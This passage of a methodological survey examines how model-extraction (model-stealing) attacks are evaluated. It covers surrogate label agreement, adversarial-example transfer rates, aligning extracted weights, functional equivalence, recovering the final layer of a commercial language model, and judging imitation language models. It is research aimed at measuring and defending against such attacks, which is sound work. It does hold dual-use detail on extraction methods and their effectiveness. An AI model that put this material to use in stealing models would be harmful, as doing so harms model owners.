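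The ceiling this experiment implies depends on which models the figures compare. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that even an attacker with the victim's exact training set cannot exceed about 93.4% agreement on the test images. This follows if the figures compare surrogates with the victim, but if they compare surrogates with each other, the ceiling is higher. Wherever two surrogates disagree, at least one of them differs from the victim, so if they disagree on 6.6% of images, their disagreement rates with the victim add up to at least 6.6%. Their average agreement with the victim could therefore be as high as 96.7%. By the same reasoning, 60.2% agreement between surrogates on uniform inputs would imply a ceiling of 80.1%.

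Under either reading, the ceiling applies to this way of training a surrogate, not to extraction in general. In the same paper, Jagielski and colleagues tried gradient matching, in which the attacker also learns how the victim's output changes with each pixel and trains the surrogate to change in the same way. This raised agreement on Fashion-MNIST from 95% to 96.5%. Few services reveal this information, but agreement was already above 93.4% without it.

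Agreement is 28 to 34 points lower on uniformly random pixels than on test images. The models are about 90% accurate on the test images, so any two of them must agree on at least about 80% of those images. Random pixels have no true label, so this minimum doesn't apply to them.

Even 60% agreement on random pixels could arise without copying. If two unrelated networks each label 77% of random images "bag" and spread the rest evenly over the other nine classes, they agree on about 60% of the images. Testing a control model that was not copied from the target on the same images would show how much agreement to expect without copying.

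Sharing both the starting weights and the order of examples raised agreement on test images by only 0.3 points compared with sharing neither. The gain was 5.5 points on uniform inputs and 6.5 on adversarial examples. Sharing only the weights or only the order did not help on any of the inputs. The training data largely determines how the networks label ordinary images, so random differences in training have little effect there. It constrains their labels much less on other inputs, so sharing both the weights and the order has more effect.

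*Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) finds that chance also matters unevenly within the test set. It measures the share of the victim's mistakes that a surrogate repeats, as

(agreement − share of inputs that both models get right) ÷ (1 − victim's accuracy).

Most of the variation between training runs came from these mistakes, and inputs that the victim labelled correctly were much more stable. Of two victims with the same architecture, the more accurate one was also easier to copy. No surrogate in the paper's experiments had an agreement rate above the victim's accuracy, which the paper suggests is an upper limit. This limit cannot be general, because the best surrogates of the product-rating model in *GraphIP-Bench* agreed with that model more than twice as often as it was correct.

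### Images from another source

*StolenLoRA* (2025) uses out-of-distribution images to test the hypothesis that even a perfectly extracted surrogate will match its victim on in-distribution inputs but not necessarily on others. The victims are large pretrained networks adapted to a new task with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

The experiment trained the surrogate on the victim's own training set to give it the best possible chance of matching the victim. The surrogate started from a different pretrained network, as it would if the attacker did not know which one the victim used. The experiment compared the two models' outputs on the victim's held-out test set and on images from CC3M, a large collection of captioned web images. The outputs diverged on the CC3M images. The paper attributes this to the different pretrained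 networks and concludes that attackers should query with in-distribution data.

The experiment's measure may overstate the divergence. For each image, the experiment computed the cross-entropy between the two models' outputs, which equals the KL divergence plus the victim's entropy. A perfect copy therefore scores 0.06 nats when the victim returns (0.99, 0.01) and 0.69 nats when it returns (0.50, 0.50). A victim is likely to be less certain about web pictures that fit none of its classes, so the cross-entropy would rise on CC3M even if the surrogate matched the victim exactly. Subtracting the victim's entropy from each score would remove this effect. A second surrogate, built on the victim's own pretrained network, could then be used to test the paper's explanation. If the explanation is right, this surrogate should diverge much less on the same images.

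## What does the transfer rate of adversarial examples show?

The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples made on the surrogate that also fool the victim. Unlike label agreement on examples made on the victim, it does not require the two models to give the same label. If the surrogate classifies an altered picture of a cat as a dog and the victim classifies it as a frog, the example has still transferred.

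### What the rate is a share of

Suppose an evaluator changes 1,000 inputs that the surrogate originally classified correctly, and the surrogate then misclassifies 800 of them. The victim misclassifies 600 of those 800, including 80 that it already misclassified before the change. It classifies the other 400 of the 1,000 inputs correctly both before and after the change. The evaluator could report at least five different transfer rates for this result.

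| Counting rule | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all inputs | 600/1,000 | 60% |
| Share of inputs that fooled the surrogate | 600/800 | 75% |
| The same, leaving out the victim's earlier errors | 520/720 | 72% |
| Share of inputs that the victim originally got right | 520/920 | 57% |
| Share of all inputs, with failures on the surrogate counted as transfers | 800/1,000 | 80% |

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) calculates the transfer rate as a share of all the examples, which gives 60% here. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) defines it as one minus the target's accuracy on the adversarial examples, which also gives 60%. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) and *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature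 Distributions* (2020) calculate it as a share of the examples that fooled the source model, which gives 75%.

The definition in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) also requires both models to have classified the unchanged input correctly, which gives 72%. The paper argues against using a share of all inputs because that figure also depends on the two models' accuracy and on how well the attack works on the source. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) divides by the number of inputs that the target originally classified correctly, which gives 57%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) tests on 500 inputs that every model classified correctly, which excludes errors made before the attack.

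The 80% comes from a formula in Oliynyk and colleagues, which scores the statement "if the example fools the surrogate, it fools the victim". Logically, this statement is true whenever the example doesn't fool the surrogate. They define the examples as ones that fool the surrogate, so attempts that don't should be left out of the sum. But if an evaluator applied the formula to every attempt, an attack that never fooled the surrogate would score 100%.

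Errors that the target model already made on the unchanged images can make up most of a published transfer rate. Wang and colleagues made adversarial examples on one ImageNet classifier and tested them on others. A simple iterative method scored 7.5% against an ordinary vision transformer but 39.7% against a network trained to resist adversarial examples. Most other untargeted methods also scored between 39% and 50% against the resistant network, however well they did against other networks. The resistant network probably misclassified more than a third of the images before they were changed.

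An evaluator can instead count how often the victim labels the altered image differently from the original, as Moshruba and Parsa did. This works badly for a victim whose answers vary randomly. On CIFAR-10, their spiking network gave its most likely label 80.9% of the time on average. The chance that two answers to the same image match cannot exceed the probability of the most likely label, so at least 19% of labels would change even if nobody altered the images. The reported untargeted rates against this network were 30–41%, and much of that could come from the network's randomness.

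### How the examples are made

An untargeted adversarial example succeeds if the victim gives any wrong label, while a targeted one succeeds only if the victim gives the wrong label chosen in advance. For targeted examples to transfer, the surrogate must therefore also match the victim on which class lies across the decision boundary.

The transfer rate also depends on the method used to make the adversarial examples. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) copied classifiers of MNIST digits and tried four ways of changing the images, with the same limit on the change to each pixel. The table shows the transfer rates in per cent.

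| Method | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 7.5 | 1.0 |
| One-step (FGSM) | 24.4 | 8.3 |
| Iterative (I-FGSM) | 57.4 | 12.2 |
| Iterative with momentum (MI-FGSM) | 40.6 | 17.0 |

The same copies therefore score 24% or 57%, and different methods work best for untargeted and targeted examples. Random noise provides a baseline for both, since it uses no information from the surrogate.

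Adversarial examples with larger changes generally transfer better. Oliynyk and colleagues collected the settings from 12 extraction papers that report transfer rates. The next table groups those papers by the largest change they allowed to any pixel. PGD and BIM are also iterative methods.

| Maximum change | Methods | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | FGSM, PGD | 1 |
| 0.03 | PGD | 2 |
| 0.03 and 0.13 | FGSM, BIM, PGD | 1 |
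| Four values from 0.03 to 0.15 | FGSM, PGD | 1 |
| Seven values from 0.03 to 0.24 | FGSM | 1 |
| 0.03 and 0.30 | PGD | 1 |
| Eight values from 0.05 to 0.90 | FGSM and one other | 1 |
| 0.20 | FGSM | 1 |
| 0.25 | FGSM | 2 |
| 0.50 | PGD | 1 |

If pixels run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 shifts a pixel by about three of the 256 brightness levels, while a change of 0.90 can turn a black pixel almost white. Oliynyk and colleagues warn that the size of the change may affect the score more than the extraction method does.

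Even the unit of the perturbation limit can be unclear. Juuti and colleagues give their limit as 64/255, or 0.25, but they scale pixels from −1 to 1, so the limit could be an eighth or a quarter of the full range. If it were an eighth, each of an image's 784 pixels could change by at most 0.25, and the total change would have a Euclidean length of at most 0.25 × √784 = 7.0. They report average lengths of 8.5 to 10.3, so the limit was probably a quarter of the range.

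Another complication is that some studies test adversarial examples with pixel values that ordinary image files cannot store. Wang and colleagues recommend saving the images as PNG or JPG files before testing them.

### Agreement and transfer in PRADA

Juuti and colleagues measured agreement and transfer on the same surrogates. Their victim models classified MNIST digits with 98% accuracy and 43 kinds of German traffic sign with 95%. In most attacks, the attacker had ten real images per class and used synthetic images for all other queries, for a total of 102,400 queries on digits and 110,880 on signs.

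Test agreement here is the surrogate's F-score averaged over the classes, not the share of matching labels. The F-score for each class combines precision and recall, taking the victim's labels as the truth. Because the average weights every class equally, a rare traffic sign counts as much as a common one. Each cell below gives test agreement and then targeted transfer, in per cent.

| Attack | Digits | Traffic signs |
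|---|---|---|
| Earlier attack using only random and synthetic inputs | 6.3 / 1.1 | 0.2 / 2.1 |
| Earlier attack designed for transfer | 95.1 / 10.6 | 16.9 / 41.1 |
| T-RND, new in *PRADA* | 97.9 / 39.3 | 47.6 / 84.8 |
| COLOR, new in *PRADA* | – | 62.5 / 27.5 |

On digits, T-RND improved agreement by less than three points over the earlier attack designed for transfer, but it nearly quadrupled targeted transfer. On traffic signs, the two measures rank the new attacks in opposite orders. COLOR, which shifts the colours of real images, gave the best agreement, but T-RND had three times its transfer rate.

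Untargeted transfer rose from 56.2% to 87.7% on digits but barely differed between the attacks on the sign classifier. In a separate comparison of five ways to make synthetic queries, four reached 100% untargeted transfer and the fifth, COLOR, reached 98.4%, although their test agreement ranged from 26% to 64%. Random noise was tested only on digits, so noise alone may also have often fooled the sign classifier.

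They also measured agreement on 4,000 uniformly random images. On digits, this uniform agreement started at about 10%, the level expected by chance with ten classes, and stopped rising after 6,400 queries. The attack that used no real images had the highest uniform agreement, but its targeted transfer rate of 1.1% was no better than that of random noise. Moshruba and Parsa later ran two of the other attacks against an ordinary MNIST network. Uniform agreement was similar, at 60.0% for the earlier attack designed for transfer and 62.1% for T-RND, but their targeted transfer rates were 11.4% and 50.3%, respectively.

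Returning full probabilities instead of labels raised the transfer rate more than it raised test agreement. Juuti and colleagues tested this using only real images, and agreement rose by at most three points. With 50 images per class, targeted transfer rose from 16% to 20% on digits and from 25% to 35% on signs, and untargeted transfer on digits rose from 48% to 65%. This may be because a probability indicates how close an input is to the decision boundary, which matters more for adversarial examples than for typical test images.

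Less noisy answers can also raise the transfer rate without changing test agreement. When Moshruba and Parsa queried their spiking MNIST network five times per image and kept the most common label, the surrogate's test agreement stayed at 90%, but the targeted transfer rate rose from 1.9% to 12.0%.

The transfer rate can also be low because the surrogate's architecture differs from the victim's. Juuti and colleagues paired five victim architectures with five surrogate architectures on MNIST. Untargeted transfer was lower in 19 of the 20 mismatched pairs than in the matching ones, by up to 85% in relative terms. Test agreement was almost always at least as high with a surrogate more complex than the victim as with a matching one.

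### Transfer between models that nobody copied

Adversarial examples also transfer between independently trained models. Wang and colleagues made examples on a ResNet-50 and tested them on a VGG-16, two ImageNet classifiers, neither copied from the other. With a limit of 16/255 per pixel, untargeted transfer was 36.5% for a simple iterative method and 98.8% for one of the strongest methods. Targeted rates were much lower for most methods, but one reached 80.5%. A surrogate's transfer rate of 75% is therefore not, by itself, evidence of copying.

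A poor copy can also have a high transfer rate. On CIFAR-10, the surrogates that Moshruba and Parsa extracted from an ordinary network agreed with it on only 23–31% of test images, yet 44–51% of the untargeted adversarial examples made with the surrogates changed the network's label. If the changed labels had been spread at random over the nine other classes, each class would have received about 5% of all the examples. Targeted examples produced the intended label 2–6% of the time, so the surrogates seem to have learned little about which inputs the network assigns to each class.

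As with label agreement, the evaluator needs a control model, and must make examples on the control and the surrogate from the same images, with the same method and limit. Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues (2021) include such a control in *DeepSteal*. They built their surrogates from a small set of labelled images and some bits of the victim's weights, which they read from the memory of a shared computer. They built the control from the images alone. They report the victim's accuracy on the adversarial examples, so a lower figure means better transfer. Examples made on the victim itself show the best result a copy could achieve.

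| Victim and measure | Control | Surrogate | Victim itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18): label agreement | 73.6% | 90.6% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18): accuracy under attack | 62.6% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Traffic signs: label agreement | 98.0% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Traffic signs: accuracy under attack | 68.3% | 43.5% | 4.3% |

On traffic signs, the surrogate beats the control by less than one point of agreement but by almost 25 points of accuracy under attack. These gains cover nearly equal shares of the distance from the control to the victim, 38% and 39% respectively. The practical advantage of transfer here is that sampling error is much less likely to hide a 25-point difference.

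On CIFAR-10, the surrogate closes 65% of the gap in agreement and 97% of the gap in accuracy under attack. This comparison is harder to interpret because the control was only 73% accurate on the task and the surrogate was 89% accurate, so part of the improvement may come from the surrogate being better at the task in general.

Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, use controls to select the examples themselves. A model's owner trains 18 surrogates on the model's labels and 18 independent models on the true labels. Each example gets the score

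(share of surrogates that give the target label) × (1 − share of independent models that give it).

The owner keeps examples that score at least 0.95. With 18 surrogates and 18 independent models, an example must fool every surrogate and no independent model, because a single exception lowers the score to 17/18, or 0.944. The owner then tests a suspect model on these examples. On CIFAR-10, the test separated surrogates from independent models perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve (the chance that a random surrogate scores higher than a random independent model) of 1.0. An earlier method reached 0.63.

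### Victims and surrogates trained to resist attack

Adversarial training teaches a model to classify adversarial examples correctly by including them in its training data. Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022), in *Careful What You Wish For*, found that it can also make a victim easier to copy. They trained one ordinary and eight adversarially trained classifiers on house numbers from SVHN, all 96–97% accurate, and queried them with ImageNet pictures. With 15,000 queries, the surrogate of the ordinary victim reached 57.5% agreement, and the best surrogate of an adversarially trained victim reached 65.8%. With 50,000 queries, agreement rose to 84.8% and 87.4%, and one adversarially trained victim was slightly harder to copy than the ordinary one. Across all their tests, surrogates of adversarially trained victims had up to 1.2 times the accuracy and agreement of surrogates of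 ordinary victims.

Surrogates of resistant victims also classified adversarial examples more accurately than surrogates of ordinary victims did. Khaled and colleagues conclude that surrogates inherit the victim's resistance, but their discussion suggests that they made these examples on the victims. If so, the surrogates may have done well partly because the examples transferred poorly to them. Making new examples on each surrogate would test its own resistance. Those examples could also be tested on the victim to measure transfer in that direction, which the paper does not report.

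The choice of denominator matters especially when the victim model resists attack well. If an attack made directly on the victim fools it on 30% of inputs, all of which it had classified correctly before, the same attack made on a perfect copy has a transfer rate of 30% as a share of all inputs and 100% as a share of the adversarial examples that fool the copy. The 30% reflects the victim's resistance, not a flaw in the copy.

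Tests that use only ordinary surrogates can underestimate the threat to resistant victims. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the expected loss of accuracy was 3.73 times as large on CIFAR-10 and 2.15 times as large on ImageNet when the attacker could choose a resistant surrogate as well as ordinary ones.

A thief can also hide the copying by training the surrogate adversarially from scratch. The fingerprint of Lukas and colleagues does not survive this training, so a model their test does not flag may still be a copy.

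## When does comparing the weights prove anything?

An evaluator who can read both models' weights can compare them directly, without choosing any test inputs. The comparison is informative if models with nearly equal weights compute nearly the same function, and if models that compute the same function have equal weights. Two-class logistic regression meets both conditions. Neural networks meet the first only loosely and fail the second.

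Two-class logistic regression turns the sum w·x + β into a probability, and two such models that return the same probability on every input must have the same weights w and constant β. Close weights also guarantee close outputs if the features have a small range. If there are ten features, each between 0 and 1, and the surrogate's ten weights and its constant are each off by at most 0.001, then the sum is off by at most 0.011. The probability is off by at most 0.003, because the curve that converts the sum to a probability never has a slope above ¼. This holds for every permitted input, which no test set could establish. But if one feature is income in dollars, an error of 0.001 in its weight shifts the sum by 50 for someone who earns $50,000.

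Even here, the outputs may not determine the weights uniquely. When a service returns only labels, doubling both w and β doesn't change any label. With three or more classes, each with its own weights, adding the same vector to every class's weights leaves all the probabilities unchanged. An evaluator has to remove this ambiguity before measuring the distance between two sets of weights.

### Identical functions with distant weights

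Direct attacks on neural networks mostly target ReLU networks. A ReLU neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a neuron has one input, no bias, an input weight of 1 and an output weight of 1. Changing the weights to 10 and 0.1 leaves the function the same, because the neuron's output becomes ten times as large and is then multiplied by 0.1. But the two pairs of weights are √(9² + 0.9²) ≈ 9 apart. With a factor of 1,000 they would be about 999 apart, so the raw distance between the weights of networks that compute the same function has no upper limit.

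The order of the neurons is also arbitrary. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the network's output. A layer of 32 neurons has about 2.6 × 10^35 possible orders. Jagielski and colleagues add that a network can contain dead neurons, which never contribute to the output.

Evaluators therefore align the two networks before comparing their weights. In their 2020 work on ReLU networks, Carlini and colleagues match each surrogate neuron to a victim neuron, then multiply the surrogate neuron's incoming weights by a positive factor and divide its outgoing weights by the same factor. These steps don't change the function the surrogate computes.

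A tiny distance after alignment is strong evidence of copying, because training is partly random and separate runs end with different weights. But a large distance doesn't prove that extraction failed. Carlini and colleagues found networks whose outputs differed by at most 2^−45 (about 3 × 10^−14) on nearly all inputs, yet their procedure could not align the weights. They suspect that networks can be equivalent in more ways than reordering and rescaling.

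If some neurons are active on every permitted input, a surrogate could match the original's outputs on those inputs even though no reordering or rescaling would match its neurons with the originals. For example, two such neurons might pass the values a and b to the next layer. A surrogate could pass a + b and a − b instead, with biases that keep both positive, and its next layer could undo the mixing.

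Weights that never affect the output cause a similar problem. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, built a toy network in which the inputs to one layer span only 8 of 64 dimensions. The layer's first weight matrix has 2,048 free parameters, and 1,792 of them affect only the other 56 dimensions. Khilar moved the matrix a distance of 42 in those directions, and the outputs changed by at most about 10^−14.

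### Small errors that grow

An evaluator can infer close outputs from close weights only if they know how much the network can amplify an error. Consider a chain of ten layers with one neuron each, all with weight 2 and no bias. An input of 1 gives 2^10 = 1,024. If every weight in the surrogate is 2.02, the Euclidean distance between the two sets of weights is only about 0.06, but the surrogate's output is about 1,131, an error of 107.

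One bad weight can also make a copy disagree with its victim on many inputs, even though it would barely change the average error over all the weights. Jagielski and colleagues attacked networks with a single hidden layer by finding inputs at which a neuron switches on and measuring how the output's slope changes there. About one estimate in 10,000 was badly wrong. The attack then used the wrong weight to compute the neuron's bias, so the bias was wrong too, and that affects the result even when the input that the wrong weight multiplies is zero. In the worst case, the copy of a 128-neuron network agreed with its victim on only 80% of inputs.

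To turn a weight distance into a statement about outputs, an evaluator can follow the error through the network. Let A and b be a layer's weights and biases in the victim, Ã and b̃ the aligned ones in the surrogate, and h the victim's input to the layer. If the surrogate's input to the layer is off by at most e_in, its output is off by at most

e_out ≤ ‖Ã‖ · e_in + ‖Ã − A‖ · ‖h‖ + ‖b̃ − b‖,

where the norm of a matrix is the most it can stretch any vector. The first term is the amplified error from earlier layers, and the other two are the errors this layer adds. ReLU never increases a difference, so the evaluator can repeat the step for each layer. The second term grows with the size of the input, so the bound holds only for inputs up to a stated size.

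### Approximate functional equivalence

Carlini and colleagues judge success by comparing the extracted model's outputs with the original's. Their criterion, (ε, δ)-functional equivalence, requires the outputs to differ by at most ε on at least a share 1 − δ of a set of inputs S. Their networks have a single numerical output, which the attacker sees in full. They use three checks.

The first is sampling, where they draw a billion inputs and report the largest error as the ε for δ = 10^−9. This slightly overstates the evidence, because the usual 95% confidence limit on δ for n sampled inputs is about 3/n, or 3 × 10^−9 here.

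The second check tries to bound the error on every input in S (δ = 0) by propagating errors from the aligned weights. The printed formula must be wrong, because it would give a bound of zero for two networks with equal biases and completely different weights. It includes the bias term but multiplies the incoming error by ‖Ã − A‖ instead of ‖Ã‖ and omits the term with ‖h‖. The published figures do not seem to come from this formula. For a network with 32 hidden neurons, it would give at most 8 × 10^−10, while the paper reports 6 × 10^−9.

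The third check uses mixed-integer programming, a way of optimising over both yes-or-no choices and continuous quantities. Each ReLU gets a yes-or-no variable for whether it is active, and a solver searches for the input on which the two networks' outputs differ most. It finds this maximum difference to within 10^−10, but the work can double with each additional neuron, so the method suits only small networks. It also can't measure the errors of the best copies, which are smaller than the solver's 10^−10 tolerance.

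The table converts some of the published results from powers of two. The first column lists the number of inputs to the network, neurons in each hidden layer, and outputs.

| Network | Attack | Largest weight error | Output error, a billion samples | Output error, bound for every input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | Jagielski and colleagues | 0.31 | 9.2 | 23 |
| 784-32-1 | Carlini and colleagues | 8 × 10^−10 | 2 × 10^−9 | 6 × 10^−9 |
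| 10-10-10-1 | Rolnick and Kording | 0.00024 | 0.0008 | 0.095 |
| 10-10-10-1 | Carlini and colleagues | 1.5 × 10^−11 | 1.4 × 10^−13 | 3.7 × 10^−12 |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | Carlini and colleagues | 7 × 10^−9 | 3 × 10^−10 | 9 × 10^−8 |

No fixed rule converts the weight error into the output error. On the 10-10-10-1 architecture, the bound on the output error is about 390 times the largest weight error for one attack and a quarter of the largest weight error for the other. Errors measured on sampled inputs are also much smaller than the bound. For the attack by Rolnick and Kording, they are smaller by a factor of about 120, either because rare inputs have much larger errors or because the bound is loose.

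The paper is unclear about the set S. Its introduction defines S as all inputs with features between 0 and 1, but its results section defines it as a ball whose radius equals the number of features. With 784 features, the first set extends to a distance of 28 from the origin and the second to 784. Weight errors have a larger effect on larger inputs, so the choice of set could change ε considerably.

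### Why nobody can simply test for equality

Jagielski and colleagues prove that testing whether two neural networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, even when both sets of weights are known. An efficient test could also be used to solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method that always works.

The proof uses one of these problems, subset sum, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target T. Let the first network always output zero. The second has one input for each number in the list, which is 1 if the number is included and 0 if not. It computes the sum s of the included numbers and then, if they are all whole numbers, outputs

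ReLU(s − T + ½) + ReLU(s − T − ½) − 2 · ReLU(s − T).

This is ½ when s equals T and zero for every other whole number. With the list 3, 5, 8 and the target 11, only the input that selects 3 and 8 gives ½, so the networks agree on seven of the eight inputs. For any list and target, the two networks are equivalent exactly when no subset of the list adds up to the target, so a test for equivalence would also solve the subset-sum problem. With 100 numbers there are 2^100 inputs, and the networks might differ on only one of them.

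The theorem concerns the worst case, so it may still be possible to prove that a particular pair of networks is equivalent. The solver in the third check sometimes comes close to such a proof.

Jagielski and colleagues evaluated their own attack on a sample of inputs. On MNIST digits, the copies gave the victim's label on all 10,000 test images for networks of up to 50,000 parameters, and on 99.98% of the images for networks of 100,000. The CIFAR-10 results are better evidence of copying. The copies again matched on every test image for networks with fewer than 200,000 parameters, and because those victims were only 29–40% accurate, the matches included thousands of wrong answers.

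Perfect agreement on test inputs is still weak evidence of agreement on other inputs. In the table above, the same attack on a network with 32 hidden neurons had an output error of 9.2 on at least one of a billion samples.

A hybrid version of the attack keeps the recovered first-layer weights, then trains a correction to the biases and a new second layer. For networks of 50,000 to 400,000 parameters, all the adversarial examples made on its copies fooled the victims. Test agreement fell from 100% to 99.31% over that range, so the transfer rate did not reflect the remaining differences.

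### What recent attacks report

Several later attacks adopt the 2020 definition. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024), which recovers weights from labels alone, and *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025), which covers neurons that output a fraction of each negative input, both report ε for δ = 0. They align the weights and propagate the errors, but refer to Carlini and colleagues for the details, so readers need to know whether the calculation followed the printed formula or a corrected one.

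Some prominent results cover only part of the attack. Recovering a ReLU layer takes two steps, first finding each neuron's weights up to an unknown factor and then finding that factor's sign. In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues reported success on a network with eight hidden layers and 1.2 million parameters. But they assumed the first step had already succeeded, and *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) points out that their claims hold only for the second step.

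Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, ran both steps on networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons. They counted only effective weights, meaning those that can influence the output on the chosen inputs, and recovered 99.90% of these on a CIFAR-10 network. However, the first layer connects 3,072 inputs to eight neurons and holds about 98% of the network's weights, so an attack that recovered only that layer would still score about 98%.

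Liu and colleagues therefore add a second measure, coverage, which is the share of inputs on which no missing weight matters. Coverage was 73.47% for this network. Much of the shortfall came from a single missing weight in the fourth layer that affects 23% of inputs. Unlike a weight count or a distance, coverage separates missing weights from imprecise ones. But they measure coverage on inputs whose features range from −1,000 to 1,000, so it may be quite different on real photographs.

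Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, report weight distance and label agreement separately. Their attack uses only the target's labels, and it needed between 5 billion and 106 billion queries to copy networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. After they scaled each hidden neuron's weights to length 1 in both models, the distance between a recovered neuron and the original was at most 9.34 × 10^−6. The two models' labels agreed on 98.477% to 100% of 100,000 random inputs from a normal distribution.

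The lowest of these figures, 98.477% agreement, shows why the weight distance is not enough. Ito and colleagues suggest that the remaining disagreement might come from numerical errors or from unrecovered neurons, which are active on at most 1% of inputs. But the attack recovered all 64 hidden neurons in this network, so of these two explanations only numerical errors remain. The errors may be in the biases or the output layer, which the reported distance does not include.

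These papers also use ε for three different quantities.

| Work | What ε measures | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Largest difference in output, on all inputs or all but a billionth | Cube or ball, depending on the passage |
| Liu and colleagues | Largest difference as a fraction of the victim's output, on about three-quarters of inputs | Features from −1,000 to 1,000 |
| Ito and colleagues | Share of inputs with different labels | Normal distribution |

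Dividing by the victim's output matters most when that output is close to zero. A difference of 0.001 is a relative error of 0.00001 if the victim returns 100, but 1 if the victim returns 0.001. The three values of ε therefore cannot be used to rank the attacks. Each team had both models' weights, so it could have run the victim and the copy on the same standard test images, which would have given at least one comparable figure.

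### One layer of a production language model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered a single layer, the last, from commercial language models. This layer multiplies an internal vector of h numbers by a matrix W to give a score for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than h, so all the score vectors lie in an h-dimensional subspace. An attacker who collects more than h of these vectors can find h and W·G, where G is an unknown h-by-h matrix.

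The paper measures success by choosing the G that brings the recovered matrix closest to the true one, then reporting the root-mean-square (RMS) error per weight. This error was 5 × 10^−4 for OpenAI's ada, at a cost of $4, and 7 × 10^−4 for babbage, at a cost of $12. The paper's introduction instead gives a mean squared error of 10^−4, which is probably a slip, since it would mean an RMS error of 10^−2.

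Choosing the best G sets millions of numbers in the copy's favour, but that alone would not produce a close match. The paper reports a reference RMS error of 2 × 10^−2 for a randomly initialised model, apparently without fitting G. For the open model LLaMA 7B, which has h = 4,096 and 32,000 tokens, a random matrix could account for only about 4,096/32,000, or 13%, of the squared size of W, so fitting G would lower the reference error by only about 7%. The attack's error on this model was 250 times smaller than the reference, which is good evidence that the attack found the right subspace.

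Matching one recovered layer to the victim's weights doesn't show that the attackers have a working copy of the model. The layer can't produce outputs without the internal vectors that the rest of the model computes, so nobody can measure its agreement with the victim. Only someone with the true weights can calculate the error, and the attackers relied on OpenAI to confirm the sizes they found. They see no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer. Khilar attributes this difficulty to weights that leave no trace in the output, as in the toy network, but has not shown how common such weights are in real language models.

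## How is success judged when the copied model writes text?

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, and the service usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce many different answers, and several may be equally good. Even a perfect copy will rarely write the same text as the victim model. If two runs of one model had a 90% chance of picking the same token at each step, they would produce the same 100-token answer only about once in 38,000 attempts.

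### How often the victim agrees with itself

An evaluator can estimate what a perfect copy would score on any similarity measure by sending the victim each prompt twice and comparing the two answers. The average score, called the victim's self-agreement, is the natural ceiling for a faithful copy.

An unfaithful copy can match the victim model's answers more often than the victim matches its own. Suppose the victim answers a question "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time. Two of its answers match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%, but a copy that always answers "yes" matches the victim 60% of the time. A score above the victim's self-agreement can therefore mean that the copy's answers vary too little. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the randomness because both models then always take their most likely token, but the comparison covers only one answer per model and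 not the range of answers that users would see.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's. They also compared two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, as a rough upper bound on how closely a copy could match ChatGPT.

| Measure | LLaMA before copying | Copy, 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
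|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Has a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

The copy's word overlap is 42.5, and the ceiling is 49.2, the score of ChatGPT itself. The copy closed 77% of the gap between the original LLaMA model and that ceiling, and 97% of the gap for lists. However, all five measures concern style, and the copies did much worse on facts.

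### What each measure rewards

Suppose the prompt is "A shop starts with 12 boxes of 8 pens and sells 30 pens. How many pens are left?" The victim answers, "The shop has 66 pens left because it sold 30 of its 96." Copy A answers, "After selling 30 pens from 96, 66 remain." Copy B answers, "The shop has 56 pens left because it sold 30 of its 96." Copy A gives the same answer as the victim in different words, while copy B changes only one digit of the victim's sentence but gets the answer wrong.

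| Measure | Copy A | Copy B | What it can reward wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 1 | 0 | Ability the copy had before it saw the victim's answers |
| Exact-answer agreement | 1 | 0 | The same answer reached by unrelated or faulty reasoning |
| BLEU | 0 | 0.76 | Shared phrases around a wrong answer |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.38 | 0.92 | Shared words in any order |
| Embedding similarity | Depends on the embedding model | Probably very high | The same topic with a different claim |
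| Judgement by people or models | High if the judge checks the sum | Low if the judge checks the sum | Confident, fluent mistakes |
| KL divergence per token | Needs probabilities | Needs probabilities | Matching on the many easy tokens |

When the copied model writes text, benchmark scores take the place of test accuracy. Evaluators usually average several benchmarks, so a gain on one can hide a loss on another. Label agreement is replaced by exact-answer agreement, which works for numbers and multiple-choice questions but not for essays.

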